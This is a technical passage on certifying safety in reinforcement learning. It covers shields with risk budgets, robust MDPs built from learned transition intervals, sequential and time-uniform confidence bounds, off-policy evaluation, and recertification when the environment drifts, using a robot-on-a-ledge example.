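Chen, Jain and Luo's second and third algorithms need only a weakly communicating environment. This means that the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy, except for states that it eventually leaves for good under every policy. The designer must instead know how much the starting state affects the total reward and cost of the best policy. The table shows how the totals grow with the number of steps n, ignoring logarithms. The first row covers earlier work by Zheng and Ratliff, as Chen, Jain and Luo describe it.

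| Environment | Regret | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|
| Transition probabilities known, safe starting policy | n^(3/4) | none |
| Ergodic, probabilities unknown | √n | at most a constant |
| Weakly communicating, efficient algorithm | n^(2/3) | n^(2/3) |
| Weakly communicating, no efficient algorithm known | √n | √n |

The ergodic result suits safety problems poorly because it assumes that the agent keeps returning to every state, including the unsafe ones. A building with a perfectly safe route is therefore not ergodic, even if a technician picks up every robot that falls. When the building is ergodic, the agent takes longer to learn if failures are rarer under the safest policy. If that policy leaves the robot lying on the floor for one step in a million, the hitting time is at least a million steps. With a mixing time of 1,000 steps, the algorithm's formula makes each block longer than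 ten trillion steps, and the robot cannot change its policy until the first block ends.

A long-run average also permits an early disaster. Suppose the limit is one unsafe step in a thousand. A robot that spends its first 1,000 steps in an unsafe state and the next 999,000 in safe ones exactly meets the limit over those million steps. If it stays safe from then on, its long-run average is zero. The same is true of a car that hits a pedestrian on its first day and never has another unsafe moment, if only the moment of the collision counts as unsafe. The excess cost in the table does little to prevent this, because later safe steps cancel earlier unsafe ones in the sum.

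If failure is permanent and every step after it costs 1, the expected long-run average cost is exactly the probability of ever failing, because a run that fails at any time averages 1 and a run that never fails averages 0. A limit of 5% would then mean that the robot stays safe forever with probability at least 95%. But if the robot can either stay safe on the long route or fall and never get up, it cannot return from the fallen state to the others, so the environment is not weakly communicating and none of the guarantees of Chen, Jain and Luo apply.

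## Blocking unsafe actions with a learned model

A shield restricts the agent's choices at every step, so the safety claim holds for any policy the agent might learn, including the bad ones it tries early in training. A certifier who relies on testing a trained policy instead has to test again whenever the policy changes. Engineers usually compute a shield from the transition probabilities. If they don't know the probabilities, they have to build the shield from data.

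### Judging each action separately

The simplest probabilistic shield allows an action if the agent could still keep its risk within δ by acting as safely as possible afterwards. Risks the agent has already taken don't count towards δ.

This rule can fail badly. Suppose the ledge is more slippery than usual, with p = 0.1%, and the robot can step off it onto the long route at any point. Taking one more step on the ledge and then leaving has a risk of 0.1%, far below 5%, so the shield allows it. The shield allows every later step for the same reason, and a robot that continues for 1,000 steps falls with probability 63%.

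*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three steps. The agent can choose to take a 10% risk at each of the first two steps, and it can't avoid a 10% risk at the third. If the limit on total risk is 20%, the agent can take one of the optional risks, which brings the total to 19%, but not both, which would bring it to 27.1%. Whether the second risk is acceptable therefore depends on what the agent did at the first step.

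### A budget for risk

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a budget to track past risk. They assume that the transition probabilities relevant to safety are known, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption.

Let β(s) be the lowest chance, under any policy, of ever entering an unsafe state from s. In an unsafe state, β is 1. The agent starts with a budget b equal to δ. At each step, it proposes an action a and a new budget b(s′) for every possible next state s′. The shield accepts the proposal if

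b(s′) ≥ β(s′) for every s′, and Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) b(s′) ≤ b.

If the agent chooses its action at random, the second condition applies to the average over its actions. The first condition ensures that the agent can always continue within its budget, and the second ensures that the budget doesn't grow on average.

Every policy the shield allows is therefore safe. When a run enters an unsafe state, its budget is 1, and we can keep it at 1 from then on. No run has a budget below 0, so the average budget over all possible runs is always at least the probability that a violation has occurred. The average never exceeds δ, so the probability of a violation never exceeds δ either.

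On the slippery ledge, each step without a fall reduces the budget from b to (b − p)/(1 − p). A robot that starts with 5% can take 51 steps before it has to leave the ledge. With the usual p of 0.00001, it can walk all 1,000 steps and still have about 4% left.

This argument applies over an unlimited time horizon. In a continuing task, a single budget has to cover the whole run, so β can be below 1 only if the agent has some chance of reaching an invariant safe set. In an episodic task, the agent gets a new budget at every reset, and the risk adds up over episodes as before.

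The usual method for computing β starts from zero in every safe state and repeats the recursion, so stopping early gives a value that is too low and a shield that allows too much. Hamel-De le Court and his co-authors use a version that also computes an upper bound on β, and they build the shield from that bound.

Budgets also get around an impossibility result. Heck and colleagues prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which a shield that uses only the history and the agent's current choice cannot make every policy safe without interfering with some policies that were already safe. In their example, the agent arrives in one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room has a safe action and an action that always ends in a violation, and the limit is 50%. A policy can take the dangerous action in one room and still be safe, but not in both. When the agent wants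 to take it in the first room, the history doesn't show what it would have done in the second, so the shield cannot determine whether the policy is safe.

One solution is to assume the worst about the other room. This keeps every policy safe, but in experiments such a shield was no more permissive than one that allows only the safest actions. With budgets, the agent must choose a budget for each room before it knows which one it will enter. It can assign a budget of 100% to one room and 0% to the other, or 50% to each, and every safe policy corresponds to some such choice. The agent therefore loses no reward under the 2025 shield compared with the best safe policy, provided that β is exact. If β is only an upper bound, the loss goes to zero as the bound tightens, as long as some policy is strictly safer than required.

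In simulated tasks with limits from 0.1% to 5%, agents with this shield stayed within the limit throughout training. Two standard constrained-learning methods also seemed to learn the constraint, but neither earned a good reward in every task. When the task was to cross a bridge over lava, the shielded agent learned much more slowly than an unshielded one because the direct path was too dangerous and it had to find another.

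### What goes wrong with point estimates

The obvious way to use this shield without knowing the probabilities is to replace them with observed frequencies. Some frequencies will be too low by chance, and an agent looking for reward may well choose the actions whose probabilities were underestimated.

Suppose a building has 20 shortcuts, each with a true 10% risk of a fall, and the limit is 5%. Someone tests each shortcut 20 times. Each has a 39% chance of producing at most one fall, which puts its estimated risk at 5% or less. At least one of the 20 will almost certainly look acceptable, and the shield will then let the robot use it. With exact binomial intervals and a total error probability of 5% split across the shortcuts, even a shortcut with no falls in 20 crossings would have an upper bound above 25%, so the shield would not allow a policy that uses it on every run.

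In tests by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, the shields built on plain ratios that missed their required safety level often earned a high reward, for example in Pacman. We would expect this if the agent gains reward by taking risks that the data understate.

A point estimate can also be too cautious. Brorholt and colleagues tested one that adds nine imaginary observations of every possible next state. After 100 steps on the ledge without a fall, this estimate would still put the chance of a fall at 7.6% per step. In one of their environments, an agent whose shield used this estimate hardly left the area around its starting position.

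### Budgets for the worst case

To make budgets work with learned probabilities, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build the shield on a robust MDP. They first sample every state-action pair and put exact binomial intervals around the transition probabilities. They then use the robust recursion to compute β(s), now an upper bound on the worst-case chance of a violation from s when the agent acts as safely as it can. The shield requires the new budgets to satisfy

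max over μ in 𝒫(s, a) of Σₛ′ μ(s′) b(s′) ≤ b,

where 𝒫(s, a) is again the set of distributions that fit the intervals.

For example, suppose a robot with a budget of 5% wants to cut across a hall. It may reach the far side, where it is perfectly safe. It may land on a wet patch, from which even the safest policy has a 10% risk of a fall. Or it may fall immediately. The true probabilities of these outcomes are 90%, 9% and 1%, but the robot's designer knows only that the first is between 86% and 94%, the second between 5% and 13%, and the third between 0% and 3%. The worst distribution that fits these intervals is 86%, 11% and 3%.

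| Next state | β | True probability | Budget if known | Worst-case probability | Budget if learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far side | 0% | 90% | 3.1% | 86% | 0.9% |
| Wet patch | 10% | 9% | 13.1% | 11% | 10.9% |
| Fall | 100% | 1% | 100% | 3% | 100% |

If the designer knew the probabilities, the move would use up 0.09 × 10% + 1% = 1.9% of the budget. In the worst case it uses up 0.11 × 10% + 3% = 4.1%. The robot can divide the rest as it likes. In the table, it adds the same amount to each state where it hasn't fallen, as the paper's implementation does. A robot that reaches the far side has 3.1% left in the first case and only 0.9% in the second, so it can afford much less risk for the rest of the run. (The budget on the wet patch can exceed the original 5% because the limit applies to the average over all outcomes.)

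If the upper bound on the probability of a fall were 5%, cutting across would have a worst-case risk of 5.9%, which is more than the robot is allowed. The robot could then cut across with a probability of at most about 85% and would otherwise have to take a perfectly safe route.

The amount of data limits how far the robot can walk along the ledge. The exact binomial bound required 180,000 visits without a fall before the robot could walk all 1,000 steps. With a tenth of that data, it could walk about 100 steps before it had to leave.

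Any policy the shield allows has a violation probability of at most δ under every set of transition probabilities within the intervals. This bound therefore holds in the real environment with confidence 1 − α, both during and after training.

Conversely, if β is exact, the shield can match the reward of any policy that is safe in the worst case. Some policies that are safe under the true probabilities may still fail the worst-case test, and the paper bounds the reward lost because of this. Let η be the largest total variation distance between a true distribution and any distribution that fits the intervals, and κ the margin by which some policy beats the limit in the worst case. With a discount factor γ, the loss as a share of the whole range of possible returns is at most

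min over T of [ γ^T + Tη/(κ + Tη) ],

leaving out two terms for errors in β. Even if a perfectly safe policy exists, so that κ is 5%, limiting the loss to 10% of the range at γ = 0.99 requires an η of about 0.00001. For a transition that is as unpredictable as a fair coin, that takes tens of billions of samples. The bound shows that the loss eventually disappears, but it is far too loose to help anyone decide how much data to collect.

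The experiments needed far less data. They covered two versions each of a data-buffering task, a grid with bombs, and Pacman, with a required probability of safety from 50% to 99% and between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair. The robust shields met the requirement wherever they could be computed, and with enough samples their reward was close to that of a shield with the true probabilities. One version of the shield was given the support, while another was given only p_min and needed a minimum number of samples to rule out unseen transitions.

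These results support the theory, but the assurance comes from the intervals. The results would be weak evidence by themselves because each evaluation used only 15 episodes. Even if all 15 are safe, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the risk is below about 18%.

### Where the samples come from

A shield needs only the transitions that matter for safety. In Pacman, the player's reward depends on which coins are left, but the danger depends only on where the player and the ghost are and which way they face. Leaving out the coins reduces the model to 4,624 states. Even so, sampling each of four moves 20,000 times in every state would take about 370 million samples.

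Hamel-De le Court and colleagues collect the samples from a simulator before the shield exists, so the guarantee doesn't cover the sampling. Unsafe actions are harmless in a simulator, but the intervals describe the simulator's probabilities, and the certifier needs separate evidence that the real ones are the same. If the samples come from a real building, somebody has to put the robot in every relevant state, including those next to the edge, and have it try every action there. Making that acceptable would require the methods for safe exploration.

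Learning from recorded data avoids the risks of collecting new data. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* builds an interval MDP from a fixed dataset, assuming it is known which transitions are possible. Its shield evaluates each action separately, so the guarantee covers single actions, not the risk over a whole run. The shield helped most when data were scarce. Across 1,000 repetitions of a Pacman task, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better on average than the typical unshielded run. In the Frozen Lake task, agents with small datasets learned to avoid the holes in the ice but never reached the goal.

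### Rebuilding the shield during training

Brorholt and colleagues want the agent to be reasonably safe while it collects the data. Their agent knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. It has no simulator that can be set to any state, so every episode begins at the same starting point. It counts transitions as it trains, and after every 1,000 episodes the algorithm re-estimates the probabilities and computes a new shield. (The timing matters, because Heck and colleagues prove that updating a shield in the middle of an episode can allow unsafe policies even if every version of the shield is safe.)

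The shield allows an action if the agent could take it and stay safe for the next h steps (100 by default) with a worst-case probability of at least 95%. If no action qualifies, it allows any action whose estimated safety is within one percentage point of the best. Like the offline shield, it does not account for past risk.

A cautious shield of this kind can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would relax the shield. An untried action looks very dangerous in the worst case, so the shield blocks it, the agent collects no data on it, and the action's interval stays wide. For a ledge that takes 100 steps to cross and has no exit on the way, a guaranteed bound would require about 5,800 steps without a fall before the shield allowed the robot onto it, but the robot can't take any of those steps while the shield blocks the ledge.

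The fallback rule can make this worse. Once the agent has used one route often, its intervals are narrower than those of other routes and it looks safer, so the shield keeps the agent on it even if an unexplored route is better. Brorholt and colleagues saw this in an aircraft collision-avoidance task, where the shield relied mostly on the fallback rule. With the default settings, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, above the 5% threshold.

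To keep collecting data, the agent ignored the shield on 5% of its steps and chose at random from all actions. When its random choices included only allowed actions, the agent eventually stopped trying anything new. In two of the five environments, this kept it from finding better routes.

Updating the shield more often did not reliably make the agent safer. With an update every 250 episodes, the final aircraft policy was unsafe in 12.9% of episodes, compared with 7.0% for an update every 2,000. In "gravity", where the agent must collect rewards near a gravity well without crashing into it, the final policy was unsafe in 0.0% of episodes with frequent updates and 8.2% with rare ones. But the frequently updated shield left the agent with a negative reward.

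### How far ahead to look

The choice of h had a much larger effect in two of the environments. "Crossroads" has two 100-step roads. One is safe, while the other gives a higher reward but is dangerous, and the agent can't change roads after the first step. The table gives averages over 100 repetitions. Brorholt and colleagues calculated the risk of each final policy from the true transition probabilities.

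| Lookahead (steps) | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Crossroads: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 25 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 21.5% | 22.16 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 6.9% | 13.55 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 1.5% | 1.24 |

In crossroads, a lookahead of 75 steps was no better than one of 6. If the 40.1% risk were spread evenly over 100 steps, it would exceed the 5% threshold within about ten steps, so most of the danger probably lies near the end of the road. By the time the danger is within range of a short lookahead, the agent has no safe action left. A certifier who got the same result with lookaheads of 6, 25 and 75 might wrongly conclude that looking further would make no difference.

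In gravity, the risk falls gradually as the lookahead grows, and the agent loses most of its reward. Some of this loss comes from not knowing the probabilities. With a shield computed the same way from the true probabilities, the agent earned a reward of 19.86 with a risk of 4.5%, compared with 8.27 and 4.0% with the learned shield at 100 steps. Errors in the estimated probabilities add up over the lookahead, so a longer lookahead raises the estimated worst-case risk even if the true risk hardly changes.

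In an episodic task, the natural choice of h is the episode length. The aircraft episodes last only 20 steps, and increasing the lookahead beyond 25 made no difference. In a continuing task, every finite lookahead leaves out some later danger. The shield also evaluates each step afresh, so the agent can keep taking small risks forever.

### What remains of the certificate

The random steps alone rule out a useful safety claim for the training period. An agent that chooses at random on 5% of its steps has a 99.4% chance of ignoring the shield at least once in a 100-step episode. Suppose one of the robot's four actions on the ledge would take it over the edge. At the same 5% rate, it has a 1.25% chance of falling at each step and a 72% chance of falling within 100 steps. To keep this risk within 5% over 1,000 steps, it could choose at random only about once in 4,900 steps.

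A budget shield could allow some exploration without breaking the safety claim. Because the shield permits random choices, a robot with an unused budget of 5% could try a completely unknown action in 5% of episodes, as the robot with the unmarked door did. In a continuing task, a single budget would have to cover all of the robot's exploration.

A different problem is that the default method for estimating the probabilities gives intervals with no PAC guarantee. The method starts with a prior interval and treats it as if it came from 5 to 10 observations. Suppose the prior interval runs from 0 to 1 and the agent then makes 10,000 visits to a transition with a true probability of 50%. If the method processes all these visits in one update, the new interval is only about 0.1 percentage points wide, but the observed frequency is typically off by about half a percentage point, so the interval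 would contain the true probability less than 10% of the time.

For a fall that nobody has observed, the same method happens to be cautious. After n visits, the upper end of its interval is 10/(10 + n), about three times the exact 95% bound when n is large. But the certifier can't state a confidence error α for the whole model, because the worst-case calculation depends on all the intervals. Hoeffding intervals would provide an α, at least for a shield computed once from a fixed number of samples, but they were sometimes too wide to be useful.

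The certifier can still freeze the final policy and certify it if it passes the zero-failure test. But a policy with a true risk of 4.0%, the average in gravity at the default lookahead, would complete all 59 episodes without a failure only about 9% of the time, even though it meets the 5% claim.

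## Renewing the certificate during operation

Owners will want to retest a good policy that fails its 59-run test, and to keep a certificate after collecting more data, retraining the robot or waxing the floor. Each of these changes can void the certificate, even though only waxing makes the ledge more slippery.

### Checking more than once

If the certifier runs 20 independent checks on a bad policy, and each has up to a 5% chance of wrongly passing it, the chance that the policy passes at least one can be as high as 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

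Extending an old test has the same effect, only more slowly. Suppose a robot's true risk of falling is 5% per run, the maximum allowed. The certifier first requires 59 runs without a fall. If the robot fails, the certifier extends the test to 93 runs and allows one fall, then to 124 runs with two falls, then to 153 with three. Each test alone would pass this robot at most 5% of the time, but the robot passes at least one of the four about 10.6% of the time. If the certifier keeps extending the test indefinitely, the robot eventually passes with probability 1. A report of three falls in 153 runs looks the same whether or not the certifier planned 153 runs from the start, so a reader can detect the problem only from a log of every check.

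A simple remedy is to divide the confidence error among the checks so that the shares add up to at most α. The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, so giving check k a share of 6α/(π²k²) works for any number of checks. The certifier still has to set the sample size of each check in advance. The table shows the penalty at the hundredth check, with α = 5%.

| How the certifier spends α | Width of a Hoeffding interval, relative to a single check | Fall-free runs needed for the 5% claim |
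|---|---|---|
| All on one check | 1 | 59 |
| Equal shares for 100 planned checks | 1.5 | 149 |
| 6α/(π²k²) for check k | 1.9 | 248 |
| α/2^k for check k | 4.4 | 1,410 |

*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* halves the confidence error at every stage, as in the last row. This adds little overhead for a few stages but is a poor choice for a certificate that the owner renews every week.

### Intervals that hold at every sample size

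A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with probability at least 1 − α, all contain the true value, however long the series goes on. The certifier can therefore check after every observation and stop for any reason. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give a formula that, for outcomes between 0 and 1, has a half-width of

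0.85 √( (ln ln(2t) + 0.72 ln(10.4/α)) / t )

after t observations. With α = 5% and 10,000 observations, this is 2.1 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a single Hoeffding interval. Better constructions in the same paper stay within twice the width of an ordinary large-sample interval over five orders of magnitude in t.

Like Hoeffding's, this formula requires more runs than necessary when failures are rare. Howard and colleagues note that the simplest confidence sequences come from the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. A version of this test works well for the ledge. The certifier keeps a score that starts at 1, multiplying it by 0.99/0.95 after each safe run and by 0.01/0.05 after each fall. Each factor is the probability of that outcome for a robot with a 1% risk of falling, divided by its probability for a robot with a 5% risk. The robot passes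 when its score reaches 1/α, which is 20.

If the true risk is 5%, the average factor is 0.95 × (0.99/0.95) + 0.05 × (0.01/0.05) = 1, and if the risk is higher, the average factor is below 1. A score that is never negative and whose expected value never rises has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value (Ville's inequality). A robot whose true risk is 5% or more therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever passing, even if the certifier checks the score after every run for years.

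A robot that never falls passes this test after 73 runs, compared with 59 for the fixed test, and each fall adds about 40 runs. A robot with a 1% risk of falling on each run will eventually pass, after about 122 runs on average, but would fail the fixed test about 45% of the time. This test seems better if a fallen robot can be put back at the start.

The certifier can get tighter intervals by deciding in advance when the last check will be. *Confidence Horizons* (Mathis and Waudby-Smith, 2026) derives intervals that hold from m observations up to a chosen multiple of m. The guarantee is only approximate, for large m, and the width is proportional to the sample's standard deviation. After any number of runs without a fall, that standard deviation is zero, so the interval would put the risk at exactly zero.

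### When the agent chooses its own data

The basic Hoeffding interval assumes a fixed number of independent observations. A learning agent decides after each visit whether to return, so the number of visits depends on their outcomes. Suppose a shortcut has a 50% risk of a fall, and the agent tries it once, then a second time only if it fell. The share of falls it records then averages 37.5%, because it stops early only when the result is good.

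The risk at each visit is still 50%, whatever happened before. The number of falls minus half the number of visits is therefore a martingale, meaning its expected next change is always zero, given everything observed so far. Martingale bounds need only this property, so the visits don't have to be independent, and the time-uniform bounds remain valid no matter when the agent stops visiting. A certifier who computes intervals from a learning agent's data should use these bounds for the transition counts.

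The same bounds can mislead a certifier who applies them to whole runs while the policy changes. The construction of Howard and colleagues allows observations to have different expected values, but the interval then covers the average of those values. If 900 runs of a perfectly safe policy precede 100 runs of one with a 20% risk, the average risk is 2%. A valid bound on that average could be below the claimed limit of 5%, although the current policy's risk is four times that limit.

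### A new policy

Fifty-nine safe runs certify only the policy that produced them, so an owner who retrains the robot every week needs 52 tests a year. To limit the chance of any false pass during the year to 5%, each test then needs 136 runs without a fall. At one step per second, the year's tests take about 82 days of walking.

A certifier who has intervals on the transition probabilities can rerun the robust recursion instead, as long as the new policy keeps to state-action pairs that earlier policies sampled well. Suppose the robot made 3,000 runs under the old policy, took the ledge in one run in 20, and never fell. It has taken 150,000 steps on the ledge. If the whole ledge is equally slippery, p is at most 0.00002 with 95% confidence, so a new policy that always takes the ledge has a risk of at most 2%. But if the new policy also makes the robot jump across a gap that no robot has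 tried, the recursion treats the first jump as a fall.

The certifier can check whether a change of policy matters by comparing how often each state-action pair is visited under the two policies. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, divide the new policy's share of visits to each pair by that pair's share of the data, and take the largest ratio. This ratio is 20 for the policy that always takes the ledge and infinite for the one that jumps the gap. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that evaluating one policy is easier than finding the best one, because it requires data only along that policy's own path.

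In environments too large to count visits to each state, the estimation error in Jiang and Xie's analysis grows with the square root of the largest ratio. This bound requires the class of functions used to predict future reward to satisfy Bellman completeness, a demanding condition under which applying one step of the recursion to any function in the class gives another function in the class. Without it, a standard method can diverge even with infinite data and a class that contains the right answer. The published bounds leave out constant factors, so a certifier can't take a violation probability directly from them.

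### Reweighting old runs

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new policy would perform from runs of an old one. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, do this without a model of the environment. They multiply the return of each recorded run by an importance weight,

Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ),

which is the probability of the run under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The unknown transition probabilities cancel, because both policies act in the same environment. If a run's return is 1 when it is safe and 0 otherwise, the average weighted return estimates the new policy's chance of a safe run.

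The certifier should weight the safe runs in this way, not the falls. If the new policy takes an action that the old one never took, the estimate is too low on average. Underestimating safety is harmless, but an estimate of the risk would miss every fall caused by that action.

The weights can be enormous. In a test on a simulated car climbing a hill, with runs of only 20 steps, the largest possible weighted return was about 10^9.4. The largest observed in 100,000 runs was about 316, and the average was 0.191. At 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound of −5,831,000 on the true value, and the empirical Bernstein bound gave −129,703. Neither bound is useful, since the true value lies between 0 and 1.

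Thomas and colleagues fixed this by replacing every weighted return above a threshold with the threshold. This cannot raise the expected value, so a lower bound on the new expected value is also a lower bound on the original one. They chose the threshold using one twentieth of the data and computed a lower bound of 0.154 from the rest.

A second test used a simulator trained on data from a large company's website, where the policy chose which advertisements to show. It took 2 million runs of the old policy to establish with 95% confidence that the new policy was better. The margin was small, so the bound was recomputed after 3 million more runs, and again after a million runs of the new policy. Because of this repeated checking, the union bound guarantees only 85% confidence that all three bounds are true.

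Longer runs make the problem much worse. If the new policy can be up to C times as likely as the old one to choose an action, the weight of a run of T steps can reach C^T. Jiang and Xie show that the number of runs needed grows in proportion to this. They give an example with one state and two actions, in which the old policy picks an action by tossing a coin and the new one always picks the first. A moderate amount of data is enough to judge the new policy, because the data only have to show what the first action does. But the old policy produces a run of 20 first actions only about once in a million runs, and reweighting uses only those runs. For the robot's 1,000 steps, the weight can reach about 21,000 when C = 1.01 but only 2.7 when C = 1.001, so reweighting suits very small policy changes.

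Some later estimators weight each reward only by the actions that came before it, and others weight states by how often each policy visits them. Both kinds help in some environments, but Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, found that neither is certain to reduce the variance for runs of finite length, and derived conditions under which they do. A continuing task has no complete run to reweight. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) describes intervals built from a few observed steps and an estimate of the rest, but they have the stated coverage only in the limit of unlimited data.

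### A changed building

Suppose robots have taken 10 million steps on the ledge and fallen 100 times. Someone then waxes the ledge, which raises p from 0.00001 to 0.0001 and the risk per run to 9.5%. We would expect about six falls over the next 59 runs, but the estimate of p from all the data would rise only to 0.0000105, still far below the limit.

To detect the change, the certifier has to look at recent data separately. The certifier could, for example, suspend the certificate if the last 59 runs contain four or more falls. This happens in about 0.3% of 59-run periods on the unwaxed ledge and about 82% on the waxed one. Because this rule detects the change only after several robots have fallen, an owner who knows about the waxing should suspend the certificate at once.

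Gradual change is harder to handle. Researchers often assume a variation budget, which limits the total change in the transition probabilities, and estimate the probabilities from a sliding window of recent episodes. A longer window contains more data, but more of it is outdated. *Online Learning of Whittle Indices for Restless Bandits with Non-Stationary Transition Kernels* (Shisher, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025), which studies the allocation of network resources, adds the errors from limited data and outdated data together. The first shrinks with the square root of the number of visits in the window, and the second is the largest possible change over the window.

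The table applies this idea to an action that the robot takes once per episode. The chance of a given outcome can change by up to 0.01 percentage points per episode. The sampling error is the half-width of a 95% Hoeffding confidence interval, and all errors are in percentage points.

| Window (episodes) | Sampling error | Possible drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.6 | 1 | 14.6 |
| 360 | 7.2 | 3.6 | 10.8 |
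| 1,000 | 4.3 | 10 | 14.3 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 100 | useless |

A window of about 360 episodes minimizes the error at 10.8 points, and further operation cannot reduce it. If the environment changed ten times more slowly, the lowest possible error would still be about 5 points.

The ledge tolerates far less drift. With the same allowance, no window supports the 5% claim if p can rise by more than 0.0000002 per run. At that rate, p would take more than 230 runs to rise from zero to the limit, and the best window is 117 runs, which must all be free of falls. With p at 0.00001, the robot completes 117 runs without a fall only about 31% of the time.

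The certifier also has to know the variation budget. Old data can't supply it, because they don't show how somebody will change the floor tomorrow. Shisher and colleagues describe a second algorithm that tries different budgets and adjusts its window to the results, and *Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a similar one. Both limit the reward lost over a long period. That isn't enough for a certificate, because the agent may discover that its window was too long only by losing reward or, on the ledge, by falling.

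### Constraints in a drifting environment

Most theory for constrained MDPs that change over time bounds the total constraint violation over many episodes. *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (2022) claims the first such bound for a finite number of episodes. The bound may be large if, in some episodes, no policy satisfies the constraint by a wide margin. *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (2023) covers transition probabilities, rewards and constraints that all change from episode to episode. *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (2024) points out that the 2023 bounds hold only for a large number of episodes and let safe episodes cancel out unsafe ones. It instead counts only the amount by which unsafe episodes exceed the constraint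 limit.

More recent results improve the bounds but often assume that the transition probabilities stay fixed. In *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, Zuo and He (2025) consider an agent that must also learn the safety threshold. They estimate the threshold from a window that always covers the same share of the history, and prove that the total violation over K episodes is of order √K, again with cancellation. Their error bound has no term for drift, and the window grows with the history. If it covers half the history, it contains 5,000 episodes after 10,000, so the estimate would fall further and further behind a threshold that kept moving.

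*Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026) instead assumes that an adversary controls the transitions at a few known steps of each episode and that the rest stay fixed. A certifier could divide the steps the same way. If only the doorway can change, because people crowd into it, the certifier can assume the worst-case transitions there and keep all the old data for the other steps.

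Experiments suggest that current methods don't handle changing environments well. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) compared safe learning methods, continual learning methods, and combinations of the two in three new test environments. The methods generally could not both keep to the safety constraints and remember what they had learned under earlier conditions. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026), an agent forecast changes and adjusted its constraints in advance. In a simulated motorway merge, it committed fewer violations than agents with fixed constraints or none. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that this depends on how well the agent estimates its current conditions.

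### Checking while the agent is moving

In an episodic task, the certifier can run every check between episodes, while the robot waits at the door. If any check fails, the next episode doesn't start. The analysis by Shisher and colleagues fits this pattern because it assumes that the transition probabilities change only between episodes.

In a continuing task, the old certificate has to cover the robot while the check runs and, if the check fails, while the robot withdraws. Suppose a certificate covers 1,000 steps, a check takes 100, and the robot may need 500 steps to get off the ledge. The check must then start by step 400. Starting by then may still not be enough if the ledge has changed. If the check shows that p has risen to 0.0002, a robot 500 steps from either end has a 9.5% chance of falling on the way out. So before the robot steps onto the ledge, the certifier has to allow for the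 possibility that the ledge may change.

The environment can also change while the certificate is in force. If p can rise by v at every step, the extra risk over T steps is at most about vT²/2. If v is one in a hundred million, this bound is 0.5% over 1,000 steps but 50% over 10,000, so certifying a longer period requires much stronger evidence that the environment is stable. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) proposes that an agent should treat a region as unsafe if conditions there may change faster than the agent can adapt.

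Without resets, the owner of a fleet also has to keep count of the robots that are no longer in service. Suppose 1,000 robots walk a ledge with p at the limit of 0.0000513. After 58,400 steps, about 50 of them are still walking, and each passes the zero-failure test. An owner who checks only the robots still in service would certify all 50.
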